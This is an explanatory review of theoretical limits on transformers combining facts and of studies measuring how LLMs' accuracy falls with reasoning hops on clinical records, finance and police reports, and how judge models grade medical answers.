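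A single layer has trouble because it collects everything at the same moment. The position that must give the answer does not yet know who the father is, so to be sure of answering correctly it would have to bring back the whole table of birthdays. A table that matches n people to n possible values takes n log n bits to describe, with the logarithm in base 2. The layer can bring back at most H(d + 1)p bits from that part of the text, where H is the number of attention heads (averages computed in parallel), d is the number of values in each average, and p is the number of bits per value. The extra 1 is for the total of the weights. If the table is too big, the layer's error rate, averaged over all possible tables and questions, is at least:

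[n log n − H(d + 1)p] ÷ (3n log n)

A common layer size in small open models is 32 heads, with 128 values per head and 16 bits per value. Such a layer can retrieve up to 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. A table of 8,192 entries needs 8,192 × 13 = 106,496 bits, so the layer must be wrong at least 13% of the time. A table of 2,000 entries needs only about 22,000 bits, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for it.

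The theorem separates one-hop from two-hop questions less cleanly than it seems to. Peng and colleagues remark that the same proof applies to a simple lookup, such as finding where Einstein was born, if the answer has to appear at the last position in the prompt. They also write that their composition results "break down for multiple layers", and current models have dozens of layers.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the theory to several layers in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. They proved that a model with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence unless its layers grow with the length of the text, whereas a small model with L + 1 layers can. By their construction, five layers are enough for four steps. The limit also applies only to extremely small layers. Even for a one-layer model reading a million tokens, it applies only if the product of heads, values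 and bits is below about 2.4, and that product is 65,536 for the layer in the example.

Written intermediate steps weaken the argument further. Once a model has written that the father is Nicolas Chopin, it only has to look up the remaining fact about him. Chen and colleagues show that even a one-layer model can compose L functions if it writes L steps. Peng and colleagues prove that the minimum number of written steps for long chains grows in proportion to √(n ÷ Hdp). For the example layer and a table of 8,192 entries, that expression is about 0.35, so it sets no practical limit.

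Another result holds for any fixed number of layers, but it depends on an unproven (though widely accepted) conjecture about computer memory. The result applies only when the chain of steps is longer than the logarithm of the text's length, which is about 11 steps for 2,000 tokens.

Models have trouble combining facts when they must answer without writing any steps, though newer models do much better. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts and found that they could not combine two of them but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used real facts, in two-hop questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and in questions with more hops. GPT-4 (2023) got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right and Gemini 3 Pro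 (late 2025) got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell to 34% at three hops, and every model was at or near chance at four.

Those models had to recall the facts from memory. When Greenblatt put tables of the facts in the prompt and repeated them, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) correctly answered every two- and three-hop question and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Much of the difficulty therefore came from recalling facts while combining them. A medical assistant works under both conditions, because it has the chart in its prompt but usually has to recall the pharmacology from memory.

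Models also did better when they could look up several facts separately and add the results than when each lookup depended on the one before. Composition theory covers only dependent lookups. Summarising all of a patient's specialist consultations counts as four hops on Basu's scale, but most of the lookups don't depend on one another, so the theory gives little reason to expect the task to be hard.

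### Accuracy by hop on real records

Basu tested the predictions this theory suggests, while acknowledging that the theorems mainly describe single layers or models of limited depth. The test used 301 of the labelled questions that clinicians had written about Stanford records. Each model received the question and a shortened copy of the patient's record, and GPT-4o mini judged the reply correct or incorrect against a clinician's answer. The table gives accuracy by number of hops.

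| Model and condition | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 37.8% | 28.3% | 28.6% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 37.8% | 26.1% | 23.8% | 14.7% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort (2025) | 36.9% | 34.8% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version (2025) | 28.8% | 34.8% | 21.4% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 30.6% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 17.6% |
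| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended thinking | 34.2% | 30.4% | 19.0% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, four written steps | 28.8% | 17.4% | 9.5% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, four times as much of the record | 30.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with dense retrieval | 40.5% | 26.1% | 26.2% | 20.6% |

All five models did worse on four-hop questions than on one-hop questions, and the trend was statistically significant for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking answered 34 of 111 one-hop questions correctly, but only 18 of 102 four-hop questions. Each extra hop cut the odds of a correct answer by 28% for Claude, 42% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-5.4.

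Errors compounding over chained steps can't alone explain these numbers. If every hop succeeded 30.6% of the time independently, Claude would get 0.9% of four-hop questions right, not 17.6%. The results fit better if some obstacle common to all the levels makes Claude fail 63% of the questions, and it gets each step right 83% of the time on the rest. Its expected accuracies would then be about 31%, 25%, 21% and 18% for one to four hops. This doesn't prove that such an obstacle exists, because two adjustable numbers can fit many gentle declines, but it shows that the low starting point and the decline could have different causes.

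The one-hop scores suggest that something other than inference also lowers accuracy. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were released almost two years apart, yet each answered 42 of the 111 one-hop questions correctly. GPT-5.4 improved only on questions with more hops. Because one-hop questions require looking up only one fact, GPT-5.4 probably failed about six in ten because it lacked the fact or lost marks for another reason.

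### Checking the other explanations

Accuracy may fall because of the length of the records. Basu cut each record to 8,000 characters, or at most about 2,000 tokens, although Claude could accept 200,000 tokens. This removed text from about 95% of the records. DeepSeek-R1 received only 4,000 characters per record because it ran on a local machine with limited memory.

To check whether the cut had removed the answers, Basu searched the shortened records for the longer words in each reference answer. At least one of them appeared for 79% of one-hop questions and for 93% to 95% of the others. Basu concludes that the cut did not put the harder questions at a disadvantage. But one shared word is a weak standard, and a long reference answer is more likely to meet it. When Basu required 30% of the words to appear, only 39% of four-hop questions passed, compared with 44% to 52% at the other levels,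 though the differences were not statistically significant. For roughly half of the questions at every level, the shortened records lacked most of the answer's wording.

Basu also ran Claude with 32,000 characters of context. Accuracy did not improve at any level, which Basu takes as evidence that the problem is reasoning, not missing context. However, 32,000 characters is only about 8,000 tokens, and some of BRIE's questions, which also come from Stanford records, depend on facts more than 180,000 tokens back. The experiment is good evidence that a little more text doesn't help, but it can't show that Claude had the text it needed.

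The types of error also fit missing evidence better than failed inference. The judge labelled 72.5% of Claude's four-hop replies as omissions, meaning the model refused, did not answer or gave an irrelevant answer. Only about 4% were reasoning errors, in which the model had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion. Reasoning errors were common only at three hops, where they made up 19%. These labels are less reliable than the correct-or-incorrect marks. Physicians agreed with 83% of the judge's omission labels and 89% of its reasoning-error labels.

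Extended thinking made little difference, but the test was weak because Claude used an average of only 70 to 136 thinking tokens per question (roughly 50 to 100 words) out of the 3,000 allowed. Increasing the limit to 16,000 tokens raised the average to between 83 and 190, and 122 of the 301 questions did not finish within 30 minutes. o4-mini provides better evidence. It used an average of 739 tokens on one-hop questions and 1,431 on four-hop questions, but its accuracy still fell by half. Longer reasoning did not remove the decline, though it could not have recovered text that Basu had cut.

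Asking Claude to write out four steps, including quotations from the record, lowered its overall accuracy from 24.6% to 19.3%. Invented facts fell from 9.6% of replies to 0.3%, while omissions rose from 58.8% to 76.1%. Basu considers omissions safer than invented facts, since a doctor who is told that the record lacks an answer can go and look. That is reasonable if the record really does lack the answer.

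Hop count was also correlated with answer type, since most one-hop questions required a fact and most four-hop questions required a piece of writing. After a statistical adjustment for answer type, the decline in accuracy became steeper, with each additional hop reducing the odds of a correct answer by 43%. But the adjustment was based on little data, because there were too few written answers below four hops to compare. Only comparison questions were numerous enough to analyze at several hop counts. Claude got 8 of 16 right at two hops, 8 of 30 at three and 4 of 20 at four. This is consistent with a real effect of hops, but it is based on only 20 correct answers.

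Finally, the marking was strict. Two physicians scored the same 100 replies, one accepting any reply whose core matched the reference and the other requiring full agreement. The lenient physician accepted 26%, the strict one 13%, and the judge model 14%. In one case, a model named one of the five cancer screenings that the reference recommended, and only the lenient physician gave credit. The physicians disagreed mostly on partial replies to questions with comprehensive reference answers, and such questions are presumably more common at four hops. Basu chose the strict standard in advance to detect failures, but did not report accuracy by hop under the lenient one, which would have been the most direct test of whether the marking exaggerated the decline.

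### When the test supplies the evidence

A better way to rule out missing records as the cause of errors is to give the model every record it needs. *CIPHER* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,427 questions about consumer finance complaints, Indian police reports and hospital discharge notes. Each question combines a condition on a structured field, such as a date, with one that can be checked only by reading the free text. A clinical question might be how many patients over 70 had a fall before admission. The model received 39 to 42 records, including every one needed for the answer and others from the same subject area that did not affect it.

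The combined score for each question uses two measures. M₁ is the overlap between the words of the reply and those of the reference, from 0 to 1. M₂ is 1 if a judge model accepts the reply and 0 if it does not. The score is their harmonic mean:

M₃ = 2M₁M₂ ÷ (M₁ + M₂)

A rejected reply scores 0. An accepted reply that shares half its wording with the reference scores 2 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. The researchers then average the scores over all questions and multiply by 100.

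None of the 135 tested combinations of five models, nine methods and the three sets of records reached a score of 50. The median was 26.5, and the highest was 48.6, on police reports. On the 500 clinical questions, the average was 22.6 and the best was 40.1, from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B (2025) with BlendSQL, a method that combines database queries with a language model's reading of the text.

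These scores understate accuracy. The judge accepted 71.8% of the replies behind that 40.1, and much of the shortfall came from wording. A correct number inside a full sentence, for example, would probably lose points for overlap. But the judge was instructed to be lenient, accepting counts within 5% of the right one and a list with only one of two correct entries and two wrong ones. The share of fully correct replies is therefore probably between the two figures.

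The clinical questions are also about groups of patients, so they are more like the population questions in EHR-Complex than like questions about one person's history. Some of the difficulty came from removing names, dates and other details to protect privacy. When Roy Chowdhury and colleagues filled the gaps in the clinical notes with plausible substitutes, the score of Llama 3.3 70B (2024) rose with six of seven methods, and the average gain across all seven was 3.7 points.

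Missing evidence lowered scores in the same experiment. Two of the methods gave the model only the five records that a search program ranked highest, instead of all 40 or so. Their clinical scores averaged 1.6, compared with 36.3 when the model had all the records and was asked to break the question into smaller ones. Five records are seldom enough to count or rank a group of patients, so a search limited to a fixed number of results can fail before the model starts to reason.

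When the systems were given all the records, their main errors were in choosing which ones to include. Two of the researchers assigned one main cause to each question that most systems had failed, using a 30% sample from all three sets. Selecting the wrong records accounted for 72.5% of failures on counts and other totals and 73.8% on rankings. On questions that only required filtering, the most common cause was misreading a condition in the text (40.4%). Arithmetic errors were rare by comparison, but the method may understate them because each question received only one label, and an addition mistake would be hard to spot once the model had chosen the wrong records.

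None of the five models was a large reasoning model, and the newest dates from 2025. A further comparison, on a 30% sample of the finance and police questions, included Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), a stronger model. It scored between 60.0 and 70.3, while Qwen3-Next, one of the original five, scored between 27.6 and 48.4. This suggests that stronger models make far fewer of these errors, but the sample had no clinical questions.

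The scores of 60 to 70 are also not comparable with the ceiling of 50 in the main test. They match the harmonic mean of a system's average M₁ and average M₂, which gives higher scores than averaging the scores of individual questions. Under that formula, the main test's best result would have been 61 instead of 48.6. Gemini's lead over Qwen3-Next is still meaningful because both scores use the same formula.

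### When the judge has to combine passages

CIPHER's judge could compare each reply with a reference answer. Long answers to open medical questions may have no complete reference, so a judge has to check each claim against the medical literature. This may require the same kind of inference that the judge is grading. To check a claim that older patients need a lower dose of a drug, for example, the judge may have to combine one passage linking age to weaker liver function with another linking weaker liver function to dose.

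Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, tested retrieval-based fact-checking on answers about mental health and prenatal care. Their system broke each answer into claims and searched 30.3 million passages for evidence. A judge model then labelled each claim as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or ambiguous. With the best search method, GPT-5.4 caught 22 (25.6%) of the 86 sentences in which clinicians had confirmed a factual error. Counting "lacking evidence" and "ambiguous" as warnings raised this to 55.8%, but then fewer than half of the flagged sentences were wrong.

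GPT-5.4 caught the same number of errors at high reasoning effort as at low effort, although it used eight times as many reasoning tokens. It caught fewer errors when it searched Google instead of the fixed collection.

Huang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) examine the judges' written reasoning for errors at each step. These are the rates for three of the six judges:

| Error | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6 27B (2026) | Mistral Small 3 (2025) |
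|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored a relevant passage | 3.2% | 12.5% | 20.6% |
| Drew a conclusion the evidence did not justify | 6.4% | 12.8% | 18.1% |
| Failed to reconcile conflicting passages | 2.5% | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| No error at any step | 89% | 79% | 64% |

GPT-5.4 reasoned soundly 89% of the time but missed three-quarters of the errors. Poor evidence is a likely reason, since only 14.5% of a sample of passages from the best search method were good on every criterion, such as covering the right group of patients and bearing directly on the claim. Mistral Small 3 reasoned least soundly but caught the most errors (34.9%), a result Huang and colleagues attribute mostly to luck.

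Clinicians found the task hard too. Five clinicians reviewed the 225 sentences that clinicians had originally marked as wrong, and confirmed a factual error in only 86. The reviewers could see the judge models' verdicts, which may have influenced them.

In Basu's study, a judge with a reference answer agreed with the majority of three physicians on 96.2% of a sample of 79 replies, so these results don't mean that such a judge misses three-quarters of errors. Even with a reference, though, replies to questions with more hops were harder to mark consistently. Basu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark GPT-4o's replies a second time, and its agreement with the original judge, measured by kappa, fell from 0.79 at one hop to 0.54 at three and 0.58 at four. Both judges' marks showed a clear overall decline in GPT-4o's accuracy as hops increased. At three hops, however, one judge's marks put accuracy at 23.8%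 and the other's at 14.3%, a difference about as large as the drop from three hops to four in the original marking.
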